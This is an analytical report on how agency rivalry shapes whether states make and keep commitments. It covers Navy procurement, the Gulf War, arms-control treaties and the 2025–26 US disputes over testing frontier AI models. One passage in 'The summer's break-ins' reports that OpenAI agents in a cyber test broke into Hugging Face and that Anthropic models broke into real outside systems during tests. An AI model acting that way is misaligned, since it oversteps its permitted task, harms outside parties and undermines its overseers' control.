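Even critics of the model expected it to do well on budgets and jurisdiction, so Rhodes (1994), in *Do Bureaucratic Politics Matter?*, tested it on the US Navy's choices of ships and aircraft. Naval officers belong to rival communities of aviators, surface sailors and submariners. The Navy's top officer, the chief of naval operations, comes from one of these communities and has great authority over what the Navy buys. The chief's preferences and influence therefore both seemed to be known in advance. The model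 predicted that an aviator would buy more aircraft and a surface sailor more surface ships.

Rhodes checked this with regressions, which estimate the effect of one factor while holding others fixed. The one for aircraft had roughly this form:

aircraft share of procurement = a + b₁ × (aviator in charge) + b₂ × (submariner in charge) + b₃ × (war) + b₄ × (year)

Each of the first three terms in parentheses equals 1 when its description is true and 0 otherwise, so b₁ is the difference an aviator makes compared with a surface sailor. The model predicts that b₁ is positive. Rhodes tested this with budgets from 1956 to 1988 and found no statistically significant effect of the chief's union. The only significant result was a long decline in the share spent on aircraft. Similar tests on the tonnage of new ships and the makeup of the fleet also failed to support the model, and if anything, the Navy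 built fewer submarines when a submariner was chief.

The participants believed otherwise. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, a surface sailor who led the Navy in the early 1970s, wrote that he had corrected his predecessors' overemphasis on aviation. But aircraft took 34.5 percent of the procurement budget under Zumwalt, about the same as the 35.5 percent under the three previous chiefs and more than the 31.6 percent under his immediate predecessor, an aviator. It is worrying that a participant could be this wrong about his own effect, because much of the evidence for bureaucratic politics comes from memoirs and interviews.

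The result is tentative. Thirty-three budgets and a handful of chiefs are too few to rule out a small effect. No submariner held the job between 1947 and 1982, and the first one arrived just after the retirement of Admiral Hyman Rickover, a powerful champion of submarines, so the effects of his departure and the submariner's arrival are hard to separate. Civilian leaders also seem to have known the candidates' leanings. They sometimes passed over a union's strongest partisans for a moderate, and Zumwalt said he was told that not being an aviator had helped him get the job. A chief's preferences may therefore partly reflect those of the people who appointed him.

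Rhodes had more success with a model based on prevailing ideas about naval warfare, such as those of the historian Alfred Thayer Mahan, than with one based on the unions' interests. For forecasting, the study is mainly a warning about inferring policy from the background of whoever is in charge. Rhodes examined only decisions made inside the Navy, so the study doesn't show whether giving a task to the Navy instead of the Air Force would have made a difference.

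### The Gulf War, stage by stage

The armed services competed with each other over shrinking post-Cold War budgets during the war that followed Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990. The president was also paying close attention, so Monten and Bennett (2010), in *Models of Crisis Decision Making and the 1990–91 Gulf War*, chose this war as a case where several models should have done well. They followed decisions from the first deployment to the postwar budgets and compared three models: presidential dominance, bureaucratic politics and organizational culture, meaning an organization's shared beliefs about what its proper work is and how to do it.

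President George H. W. Bush dominated the largest choices. General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, initially favored only protecting Saudi Arabia, but Bush set the goal of reversing the invasion, with little consultation. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney thought that Powell and the regional commander, both Army officers, were offering the president too few options, and sent aides directly to the other services for more. Powell told one of the aides to stop freelancing. Cheney and Powell both worked at the Pentagon, so a forecaster who assigned a single position to "the military" would have missed their dispute.

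The agencies had more influence over Bush's options. At the first full meeting of the National Security Council after the invasion, the commander presented two: air strikes from carriers and an existing plan to send between 100,000 and 200,000 troops. Allison's organizational process model would predict something like this short list. The list did not determine the outcome, because Bush and Cheney had the time and the will to demand more options.

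The services also shaped how the war was fought and what the United States had to fight it with. Before the war, Congress had approved $600 million for fast transport ships, but the Pentagon shifted the money to other programs or left it unspent. When the crisis came, only about a third of the reserve transport fleet deployed on schedule, and the military had to hire commercial ships, often at inflated prices. This resembles a state failing to keep a commitment, because Congress had supplied the money but the agency responsible for spending it had other priorities.

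A simple desire for bigger budgets doesn't explain the services' behavior. The Air Force had long disliked the A-10, a slow aircraft designed to support troops on the ground, and planned to retire much of the fleet. Powell and the regional commander increased the number sent to the Gulf. The roughly 150 A-10s there destroyed about 1,000 tanks and 1,200 artillery pieces, around a quarter of Iraq's arsenal. The Air Force could have used this success to ask for money for more A-10s, but it renewed its plan to cut the A-10 force by 75 percent. Monten and Bennett attribute this to Air Force officers' belief that supporting ground troops was not their service's purpose.

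They concluded that bureaucratic politics best explained how mid-level career officials behaved, how options were formulated, and the budgets after the war. Culture explained many of the details better, including why some generals risked their careers to defend their service's way of fighting. But this is only one war, and culture could be used to explain almost any refusal after the event. A forecaster would need earlier evidence of an agency's culture, such as which kinds of work it promotes people for. With that evidence, a forecaster could at least predict that the agency will neglect work it considers marginal, even if the work comes with money. An intelligence service might neglect its AI testing unit, for example, if it mainly promoted people who ran operations.

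### Agencies as sources of information

Agencies may influence a decision without bargaining, by determining what the leader knows. Tyler Jost's book *Bureaucracies at War* (2024) develops this idea across 152 countries between 1946 and 2015. According to Mastro's 2025 review of the book, *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, the important differences lie in the rules that connect agencies to the leader and to each other. In integrated systems, diplomats, soldiers and intelligence officers advise the leader together and can check each other's claims. In siloed systems, each agency reports upward but can't see what the others say. In fragmented systems, the leader largely shuts the agencies out.

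Jost found that states with integrated systems were more likely to achieve their goals in the international crises they started. The case studies suggest why. Mao Zedong consulted widely during a crisis over Taiwan in 1962, but had cut himself off from the bureaucracy by 1969, when China misjudged the Soviet response to a border clash. In 1999, Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, approved a military operation in the Kargil area of Kashmir with no good way to check what the army was telling him. Arguments between agencies can therefore improve a decision if the leader hears them, so forecasters may be wrong to treat every visible quarrel as a bad sign.

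Mastro praised the book but doubted that agencies usually have clear facts that a better system would pass on to the leader. Officials may be as uncertain as the leader or may interpret the same evidence differently, and a leader may still dismiss accurate information that conflicts with an existing belief. Jost himself argues that leaders tend to weaken integrated systems when they fear that well-informed officials could damage them politically. The system is then partly the leader's choice, so some of its apparent effect may be due to the leader's situation.

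The book's statistics also measure whether states got what they wanted, not what they decided to do. They support the link from agencies to influence, but they don't show that one can predict a policy from the agencies' positions. A later article, *Lost in Transmission* (Jost 2025), argues that agencies can also distort what a leader tries to tell other governments. If so, a rival state might doubt a sincere promise because the officials who delivered it changed its meaning.

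### A treaty with a price at home

None of these studies deals directly with a promise to another state. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is a useful case because the US military was asked to accept limits on its own weapons program and put its conditions in writing. The treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated it in under two weeks in July and signed it on August 5.

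A week later, the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed the treaty's military disadvantages in their *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, August 12*. The Soviet Union was ahead in very large weapons, and the United States would not be able to catch up. The United States was ahead in small weapons, but the Soviet Union could probably catch up by testing underground. The chiefs thought undetected Soviet cheating would make relatively little difference to the overall balance. They also hoped the treaty might deepen the split between Moscow and Beijing and slow the spread of nuclear weapons, and they judged that these gains outweighed the technical losses.

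The chiefs supported the treaty only "if adequate safeguards are established". The safeguards were an aggressive program of underground tests, modern weapons laboratories, readiness to resume tests in the atmosphere and better detection of Soviet tests. The chiefs' most serious worry was that the treaty would make the West complacent.

The chiefs had no vote on ratification, but many of the senators who did wanted to know what the chiefs thought. Time reported in 1963 that committee members were particularly anxious to hear from the chairman, General Maxwell Taylor. Taylor told them the chiefs supported the treaty, but some senators remained uneasy about how the chiefs had reached that position. According to *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. Approval needed two-thirds of those voting, so the treaty would have failed if 15 supporters had switched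 sides. Nobody can know whether open opposition from the chiefs would have moved that many, but the possibility gave Kennedy a reason to bargain with officers he could command. Bendor and Hammond thought outside support, such as the chiefs might have found in the Senate, might make such bargaining rational.

The other two models also explain a good deal. Kimball and Boese's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40* notes that the negotiations came only months after the Cuban missile crisis, which had shown both governments how dangerous their rivalry was. A unitary-actor model would predict greater interest in restraint after such a scare. Kennedy also wanted the treaty. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* credits him with winning over a fearful public and a divided Senate in the two months after the signing.

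Even the exemption for underground tests has two explanations. It allowed American weapons scientists to keep working, which the chiefs wanted, and it removed the need for inspections on Soviet territory, which the Kremlin had resisted. The safeguards are slightly better evidence of bargaining, although a unitary state worried about a sudden Soviet withdrawal would also want to stay ready to test. The unitary-actor model leaves out that one part of the government made its support depend on what another part would do.

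Kennedy seems to have made this decision himself, on terms that a powerful agency helped to set. Knowing the chiefs' position would have helped a forecaster predict the safeguards, and perhaps the size of the Senate majority, more than whether Kennedy would seek a treaty. The statement was secret, but Taylor testified before the vote, so a forecaster would have had some of the evidence in time. The arrangement also made the promise easy to keep, because the agencies that might have resisted the treaty could move their work underground instead of stopping it. The United States continued testing underground until 1992.

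### A promise the leadership had already decided to break

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention on April 10, 1972. The convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. According to CISSM, a security studies center at the University of Maryland, the American and Soviet negotiators had removed a ban on research and provisions for inspections from an earlier British draft. At the end of 1971, the Communist Party's Central Committee under Leonid Brezhnev had approved a huge expansion of the Soviet program. The program violated the convention from the day it took effect in March 1975.

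*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) attributes the decisions behind the program to the Politburo, the Central Committee and the military's General Staff. The political leadership that accepted the Biological Weapons Convention was therefore also responsible for the program that violated it. In Putnam's terms, this was voluntary defection. There is no sign that Brezhnev meant to keep the promise his diplomats had made but could not get the military to go along.

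The unitary-actor model handles the case fairly well. The United States had ended its own offensive program in 1969, but in a prisoner's dilemma a state is most tempted to cheat when its rival is holding back. The lack of inspections also made cheating safer. The United States and Britain did not formally protest until May 1990, fifteen years after the convention took effect. With the payoffs from the earlier example, a state that expected to cheat undetected for that long would prefer restraint only if it valued each year at least about 95% as much as the year before, compared with 50% if detection took one year. The payoffs are invented and Western governments had suspicions before 1990, but weak verification would have a large effect under many other assumptions.

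Agencies and scientists still mattered, probably most in creating the option. Soviet biology was far behind the West's, and Zilinskas describes how scientists who wanted to bring genetic engineering to the Soviet Union "played the military card" by presenting it as a source of new weapons. This resembles the Gulf War, where organizations shaped the options and leaders chose among them. It doesn't clearly show rivalry, since the scientists and the military could both get what they wanted from the same program.

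The Foreign Ministry's part is harder to judge. According to slides from the University of Maryland (2013), Kanatjan Alibekov, an official of the program's civilian arm, brought deputy foreign minister Victor Karpov a reply to the 1990 protest that denied everything. Karpov answered, "I know that none of what is written here is true." So at least one senior diplomat knew of the deception by then, but this does not show whether anyone in the ministry had objected in 1971, or could have stopped the program by objecting. Milton Leitenberg interviewed former Politburo staff, Foreign Ministry officials and weapons scientists. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), Leitenberg's testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives, concludes that an American disinformation effort did not affect the decision to violate the convention. That removes one possible foreign cause but does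 not show that there was a domestic dispute.

More evidence may never appear. Zilinskas notes that all Soviet documents on the offensive program from that time remain classified, and that even managers in its civilian arm weren't cleared to know how the top decisions were made. There could have been a bitter dispute that left no public trace. A forecaster in 1972 would have known even less, but could have seen that the convention contained no inspections. The simpler model would therefore have been more useful as a warning than a study of Soviet agencies.

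Boris Yeltsin ordered an end to the Soviet biological weapons program in 1992 and publicly admitted that it had existed. Under the leader-dominance model, his order should have ended the program. Zilinskas reports that parts of it continued in Russia and that the military's biological institutes stayed closed to outsiders. The organizations may have continued the work despite the order, which would be good evidence that implementing agencies matter. But the next president, Vladimir Putin, may have wanted the work to continue, and the available evidence doesn't show which explanation is right.

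### Which links hold up

The evidence is weakest for the claim that agencies' positions determine policy outcomes. Rhodes tested for this link where it should have been strong and found none, and top leaders made the main decision on both treaties. Agency affiliation is a poor predictor of senior officials' positions in a crisis, but it seems to work better for career officials dealing with their own programs. There is more support for the claim that agencies influence information, options and terms, as the test ban's safeguards suggest in the case of terms.

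The best evidence on compliance is the case in which Congress approved money for transport ships and the Pentagon didn't buy them. The example is persuasive, but none of these studies measures compliance across a large number of promises, so they don't show how often an unwilling agency defeats a commitment or how often it complains but does the work anyway.

A forecast that depends on several judgments can be unreliable even when each judgment is fairly reliable. Suppose a forecaster has an 80 percent chance of being right about each of three things: the agencies' positions, their influence, and the outcome that follows from the two. If the errors are independent, all three judgments will be right only about half the time (0.8³ is 0.51). Once a state has adopted a commitment and named an implementing agency, the forecaster no longer has to predict adoption and can ask whether that agency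 wants the task and has done similar work before. With two judgments at 80 percent, the chance that both are right is 64 percent. These figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that agency divisions should be more useful for predicting which AI safety commitments a state keeps than which ones it makes.

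## Did agency rivalry decide how the US reviews frontier models?

For most of 2026, US officials fought over who should test frontier models before release. Because Donald Trump was president throughout, the year is a fairly good test of how much this rivalry affected both making a commitment and keeping it. The rivalry did much to determine which office got which job, but it seems to have had little effect on whether Trump signed an order at all. Its effect on what happened afterwards is harder to judge.

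### Alarm over Mythos

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access only to selected partners, and OpenAI soon previewed a similar model to its own chosen group. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with financial executives. Federal agencies rushed to get access to Mythos.

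Commerce's testing center, CAISI, had just lost its new head, Collin Burns, after four days. Commerce said it chose Chris Fall instead while Burns was still onboarding, as Mitchell reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). A Washington Post report, cited by the government technology news site MeriTalk, attributed Burns's departure to his past work for Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon. If the Post is right, hostility to Anthropic explains his departure, whether or not any agency was competing for CAISI's work.

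On May 5, CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Fortune (2026) reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Within days the announcement disappeared from the website. A source told Axios (*AI executive action stalled by infighting*) that CAISI's staff had instructions to take the page down but no explanation. The deletion is weak evidence of rivalry. A rival agency may have wanted CAISI out of the way, but the White House was drafting an executive order and may have wanted no announcements before the president's own.

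The agencies' proposals are better evidence. Commerce wanted testing to stay civilian. National security officials wanted intelligence agencies to do it, and the Office of the National Cyber Director suggested a large evaluation center under the director of national intelligence. Commerce officials objected that companies would stop cooperating and that other countries would see the tests as a military tool. A third group opposed anything that might slow the industry. People involved called the dispute a "knife fight", according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*.

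### Who wanted what

Most reports of these positions come from anonymous officials and lobbyists, many of whom had a stake in the outcome, but the broad pattern is fairly consistent across outlets.

| Person or agency | Position in 2026 | What the job would have suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Scott Bessent, treasury secretary | Wanted quick action and some review of models before release | Opposition, if the Treasury behaves like an economic planner |
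| Susie Wiles, White House chief of staff until November | Encouraged some oversight but played down talk of an "FDA for AI" | No clear view |
| Sean Cairncross, national cyber director until November | Wanted a leading role for his office, which proposed the new evaluation center | A bid for control |
| Commerce Department | Wanted testing to stay at CAISI | A bid for control |
| National Security Agency (NSA) and other intelligence agencies | Competed with Commerce to run the tests | A bid for control |
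| Pete Hegseth, defense secretary | Publicly hostile to Anthropic | Resistance to limits on the military, but not a feud with one supplier |
| Emil Michael, Pentagon official | Wary of a slowdown and of rules that would shield the largest AI companies from competition | Roughly this |
| David Sacks, outside adviser to Trump | Opposed mandatory review and any new regulator | No prediction, because he ran no agency |

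The saying about where officials sit explains the fight over control, since nearly every agency wanted it for itself or an ally, but it is less useful for explaining what policies they favored. Bessent pressed harder than anyone for oversight, though one might have expected his department, the Treasury, to worry most about growth. In hindsight this is easy to explain, because the Treasury also looks after the financial system and Mythos might have helped someone attack banks. A forecaster who had classed the Treasury as an economic planner in March would have got its position wrong, but could have corrected the mistake after the April meeting with financial executives, more than a month before the first planned signing.

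The Pentagon had no single position. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was competing to run the tests, while Michael worried that oversight would slow development. Hegseth's best-known view was about one company. The White House's National Economic Council was also divided. Its director, Kevin Hassett, said in early May that the government was studying a process for future AI models "just like an FDA drug". Wiles and Sacks quickly played this down, and Hassett later said nobody wanted a giant new bureaucracy. His deputy, Ryan Baasch, helped Sacks push for language that would rule out licensing.

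Cairncross's position is the hardest to classify. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bessent thought Cairncross was moving too slowly to protect infrastructure and the financial system, and that the two disagreed about their roles. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) lists Cairncross with Bessent and Wiles among those who saw Mythos as a national security emergency. His office also wanted a large evaluation center, so his quarrel with Bessent looks like one over turf and speed, not over whether the danger was real, and he might have dropped it if he had been given the lead.

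### An order canceled and an order signed

On Wednesday, May 20, the White House invited the heads of leading AI companies to watch Trump sign an executive order the next afternoon. About three hours before the ceremony, with some executives already on their flights, it canceled the event. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes an official who said Sacks had called the president that morning without telling anybody and "derailed it".

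Sacks, Trump's AI czar until March, now co-chaired a presidential advisory council. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI also spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*. Neither Bessent nor Cairncross knew that Trump would postpone the signing.

According to *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* (Frazier, 2026), Sacks's main arguments were reportedly that the order might slow American companies while their lead over China was narrow, and that companies were already letting the government test their models, partly through CAISI. Overlapping programs can help a state keep a promise to test, but here one agency's program became a reason not to start another.

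Trump signed a revised version on June 2, twelve days after the cancellation. Comparing it with the leaked draft shows how little had changed.

| Clause | Leaked draft, May | Signed order, June 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Government access | Up to 90 days before release | Up to 30 days before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners |
| Participation | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Licensing | A clause denies any authority for mandatory licensing | The same clause, word for word |
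| Which models count | The NSA leads classified tests that set the threshold | The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials |
| Who designs the tests and the framework | Several agencies, with the NSA doing the classified evaluations | The Treasury, the NSA and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency |
| Commerce's part | Its standards institute, NIST, helps define which models count | NIST's director is one of several officials to consult, and CAISI goes unmentioned |
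| Sharing of software flaws | A clearinghouse under the Treasury | A clearinghouse under the Treasury |

The text of the signed order is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). For the leaked draft, the table relies on articles that quote or summarize it, and these are not fully consistent. The Next Web describes a stronger version that gave CAISI a formal mandate and required companies to report to the government. That is hard to reconcile with the leaked text that Frazier and Rozenshtein quote, which required nothing of AI developers.

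Accounts of who won have a similar problem. Axios's *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* cites a source who said that Sacks had secured the shorter window, a voluntary framework and a limit to advanced models, while others wanted a mandatory scheme. The source also said that Sacks and Baasch had pushed for the clause against licensing. Only the shorter window is clearly new, because the draft was already voluntary, covered only frontier models and contained the licensing clause. Sacks may have won those points before May 21, or the source may have given him too much credit.

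The cut from 90 days to 30 still mattered. Frazier and Rozenshtein mention a recent three-month period in which companies released six models. At that rate, the government would have about six models under review at any time if it took the full 90 days for each, and about two if it took 30. The shorter window gives testers less time to find a problem, but it also makes the promise much easier to keep with a small staff.

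### What each model makes of May and June

The unitary-actor model explains why the government considered an order at all, since Mythos was a new danger. It can also explain the revision, because a state that feared losing its lead over China might reject a 90-day wait and accept a 30-day one.

The timing is harder to explain, because no new fact about China or Mythos appeared between the invitations on Wednesday and the cancellation on Thursday. A single decision-maker would presumably have weighed a 90-day delay before inviting anyone. Bessent and Sacks also drew different conclusions from the same rivalry with China. Bessent wanted review. Sacks argued that Chinese models would have advanced cyber capabilities within about six months, so the United States should strengthen its own systems instead of worrying about American labs. A forecaster could not have predicted which policy the state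 would choose just from knowing that both men cared about American security.

The bureaucratic-politics model explains the cancellation poorly. By May 20, the officials who had argued over the draft had a text that the White House was ready to sign. If bargaining among agencies had decided the outcome, Trump would have signed it. Two company executives and an adviser who led no agency reportedly helped stop it, and the two officials most involved in the response to Mythos learned of the cancellation afterwards. The model could still fit if Sacks is counted as a veto player, although he had no formal power to block anything. Even then, a forecaster would have needed evidence before May 21 that Trump would listen to Sacks over Bessent.

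The model is better at predicting who got which job. Axios quoted an industry source who could not see why the Treasury should lead on software flaws, work that usually belongs to CISA and NIST. A forecaster who looked only at formal responsibilities would have expected one of those two to run the clearinghouse, while someone who had followed Bessent's growing influence since April would have been more likely to pick the Treasury. The NSA's power to decide which models count also reflects its influence in Washington. These assignments seem to have changed little between the draft and the signed order, even though the president had rejected the draft. Presumably he cared about the burden on companies and left the rest to his officials.

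Leader dominance explains the cancellation best. Trump had revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, and one source told Axios that he "just hates regulation". The cancellation also fits Krasner's exception for neglected issues, since the draft advanced until Trump looked at it closely. But a forecaster relying on his dislike of regulation would probably have predicted no order, and Trump signed one less than two weeks after the cancellation. Domestic politics may have helped change his mind. Days before the planned ceremony, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures in Trump's movement had urged him to make testing mandatory, and midterm elections were approaching.

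The phone calls and Trump's own dislike of regulation probably both played a part. The people who blamed Sacks included officials whose work he had undone, while those who stressed Trump's views had reason to play down the lobbying. The ceremony would most likely have gone ahead without the calls, but a president who wanted the order would not have dropped it because of a few calls, especially since many tech companies supported testing. Musk's call doesn't prove that he opposed testing itself, since his company had agreed just two weeks earlier to let CAISI test its models.

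For forecasting, access to the president may have mattered more than agency rank. Congress created the national cyber director's office in 2021 to coordinate work on this kind of problem, but gave it little authority of its own. Frazier cites an early analysis that concluded the director's influence would depend on having the president's confidence. In May, an adviser outside the White House staff had more of the president's confidence than the director did.

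### Licensing by another route

A clause in the June order disclaimed any intention to license AI models, but it applied only to the order's section on frontier models, so it didn't stop Commerce from using other powers. In the second week of June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter imposing export controls on the company, and Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models went offline. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) judged that the controls effectively created a licensing regime that might later extend to other companies.

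The June order gave Commerce a small part, but the department still had its power over exports. According to Axios, Lutnick had been out of favor in the White House, and the letter put him back in a leading role. He may have acted partly to regain favor, though the department may simply have been responding to safety concerns about Anthropic that Amazon had raised with Bessent. Either way, a forecaster who ranked agencies by their place in the order would have underestimated Commerce. The letter also gave other companies a reason to cooperate with a voluntary review.

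Cairncross and Bessent kept quarreling. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. By September the visible contest was between Commerce and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Curi (2026), in *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*, described the two competing for influence at a meeting of G20 ministers in North Carolina, where US officials were presenting their own policy as an example to other countries. A White House spokesperson called this account "fake news".

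### The summer's break-ins

The government gained a new reason to act in July, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 agents took part in the attack. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during tests, and analyzed them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026).

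These events can't explain the June order, which came first, and they aren't needed to explain the timing of the August framework. The order gave agencies until August 1 to design a framework for reviewing models, and CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the administration finalized one at about that time. The break-ins may have made the framework stricter, but the White House didn't publish it.

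They probably had more influence on what the government did next. On August 5, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that officials and companies were working on secret safety measures, while lawmakers complained of an "ad-hoc" strategy. Senior officials were meeting almost daily to discuss possible guardrails, according to *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (Hindustan Times, 2026). One proposal was a body modeled on FINRA, through which the US securities industry regulates its own brokers. Sacks opposed any new regulator.

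In mid-September, Trump was still publicly calling fears about AI safety a "hoax" while his officials debated them, according to Raw Story's *Trump frantically papers over disputes in his White House* (2026). On September 29, the administration produced an order on what it now called "super intelligence" and an accord with AI companies. The approach relied heavily on companies policing themselves. According to Curi's *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (2026), Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, and other officials argued that outside audits and direct reports to company boards would have serious consequences under securities law, comparable to those of government oversight.

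If the state were a single actor responding to danger, the break-ins would probably have led to stricter commitments than Mythos did. As far as the public can tell, they led to more meetings, voluntary measures by companies and a study, which is closer to what Trump had said he wanted than to what Bessent had been asking for. But the unpublished framework may be much tougher than the public statements, so this is only moderate evidence against the unitary-actor model.

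### A task force to settle the argument

In early October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", in effect making him the administration's AI czar. The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026). Its report should arrive around the end of January 2027.

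The rival camps all have ties to the Super Intelligence Force. Ruberry reported in *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026) that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission leads it with Clayton. Kupor is also a co-chair, and Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) lists Vice President Vance and Bessent as members. Kupor said there was "no daylight" between the president and anyone else, but also that people had different views and that everything in Washington was political.

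The choice of Clayton put an intelligence official in charge of the study, which is different from running tests. It looks like a late win for the side that wanted the intelligence agencies to do the testing, but there is no evidence that it grew out of the cyber director's proposal for an evaluation center under the same office. Kupor suggested publicly in October that one outcome might be to divide AI regulation among different agencies. The bureaucratic-politics model would predict such a result because each agency would keep some authority. Forecasters can treat his suggestion as a prediction and check it when the report comes out.

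### What the government has kept

The June order included three commitments on frontier models that outsiders can at least partly check: to create a classified way to test the models' cyber capabilities, to design a voluntary framework, and to review the models that companies hand over. The framework was ready roughly on time. Sources told Curi that by early October the government had used the review process for top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

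Commerce managed those reviews, which is surprising because the order had given the work to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA and left out Commerce's CAISI. Allison's organizational process model offers a plausible explanation. CAISI had evaluated models more than 40 times before the order, so it already had staff, contacts and a routine, while the more powerful agencies had much less practice. In June, a forecaster would have done better by looking at which agency had done similar work before than by looking at who had won the rivalry.

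The government has been much less willing to publish. In June, the Office of Senator Budd (2026), a Republican, wrote to ask the White House about the reported halt to CAISI's publications. In August, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained that CAISI had stopped publishing information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The framework was still secret on October 13, when Conner (2026) called it a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* and noted that outsiders could not tell which models it covered or whether companies could share them with other governments.

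Secrecy is expected when the NSA has a large part in the testing, because intelligence agencies classify things by habit. But the White House also had its own reasons to avoid publicity, and the May order had shown how quickly a published rule could attract opponents. The order didn't commit the government to publishing the results, so withholding them doesn't violate it. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether the reviews were thorough or changed anything about a model before release.

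Staffing is the weakest part of the order, which contains no new money and depends on whatever Congress provides. According to the Brennan Center, a policy institute, CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all of its senior career officials, and had gone without a Senate-confirmed leader since Trump took office. A White House budget proposal would have cut another $700 million from the agency. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Fall, who had replaced Burns at CAISI, resigned in July after three months. NIST's director took over as acting head, becoming CAISI's third leader since April.

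Judged by the same definition of keeping a commitment as the others, the government has carried out at least part of this one but has neglected its staffing and funding. A forecaster who treated the spring's infighting over who was responsible as a warning sign would probably have expected fewer reviews. The companies' cooperation may be the main factor such a forecast would have missed. They had agreed to testing before the order, and after the letter to Anthropic they had more to lose by refusing.

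### A change of officials under the same president

After the Republicans' losses in the November midterms, many of the people involved left their jobs. Stephen Miller replaced Wiles as chief of staff on November 6, as Barmann reported in *Susie Wiles, First-Ever Female Chief of Staff at the White House* (2026). On November 19 the White House confirmed that Cairncross was leaving. Some officials said that Miller had pushed him out and that Cairncross lacked the credentials for the job, while others called the departure amicable, according to Inquisitr's *Sean Cairncross exits cyber director role* (2026). The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, became acting cyber director.

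CAISI has been renamed CAISSI, and its duties include being the industry's main point of contact for testing, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. That is a larger role than the June order gave it, but it may have lost some independence. In PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the Associated Press reported in early November that the administration had asked CAISSI's officials to report informally to a White House office as well.

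Wiles' departure may matter most. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy* describes her as the person who had coordinated the agencies on AI for eight months. In June, Axios had written that she was not typically involved in day-to-day AI policy. Either her role grew or reporters misjudged it. In both cases, a forecaster who estimated each player's influence in June and did not update it would have had a poor estimate by November.

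Her replacement also provides a test of the unitary-actor model. The president is the same, the rivalry with China continues and the known dangers have, if anything, grown since June. If the reviews still lapse under Miller, that will be fairly clear evidence against the model. Defenders of leader dominance could still argue that Trump had lost interest, but they would need evidence from before the lapse. If the reviews continue much as before, the fights among Bessent, Cairncross and Commerce probably mattered less to keeping the commitment than they seemed to at the time.

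## Which US commitments survived the change of president in 2025?

Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden on January 20, 2025, but the federal agencies stayed largely the same. What happened to commitments that Trump disliked, but that the agencies running them were willing to continue, can therefore show how much the president decides.

The transition was an imperfect natural experiment because other things changed around the same time. New political appointees took over the departments, Republicans had just gained control of the Senate, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that made the American lead look smaller. But the agencies' legal duties and routines changed much less than White House policy did.

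### What the United States had promised

The most important commitment was Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on October 30, 2023. The order required companies to tell the Commerce Department about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (Federal Register, 2023). They had to describe how they protected the model from theft and report the results of red-team tests, in which experts try to make a model do something dangerous. The order also gave Commerce's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) 270 days to write testing guidelines, and gave the Energy Department 270 days to plan tools for checking whether models could help with nuclear, biological or chemical threats.

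Two days later, the Department of Commerce announced that it would set up a US AI Safety Institute inside NIST. Most of the other commitments came from the institute or from agencies with duties under the order.

| Commitment in January 2025 | Legal form | Host | Money of its own | Fit with the host's usual work | Fate in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company reports on the largest models | Executive order | Commerce | None | Fairly good, since Commerce already surveyed defense suppliers | Ended |
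| US AI Safety Institute | Decision by Commerce | NIST | $10 million in 2024 | Good for measurement, less so for judging dangers | Renamed, with a new mission |
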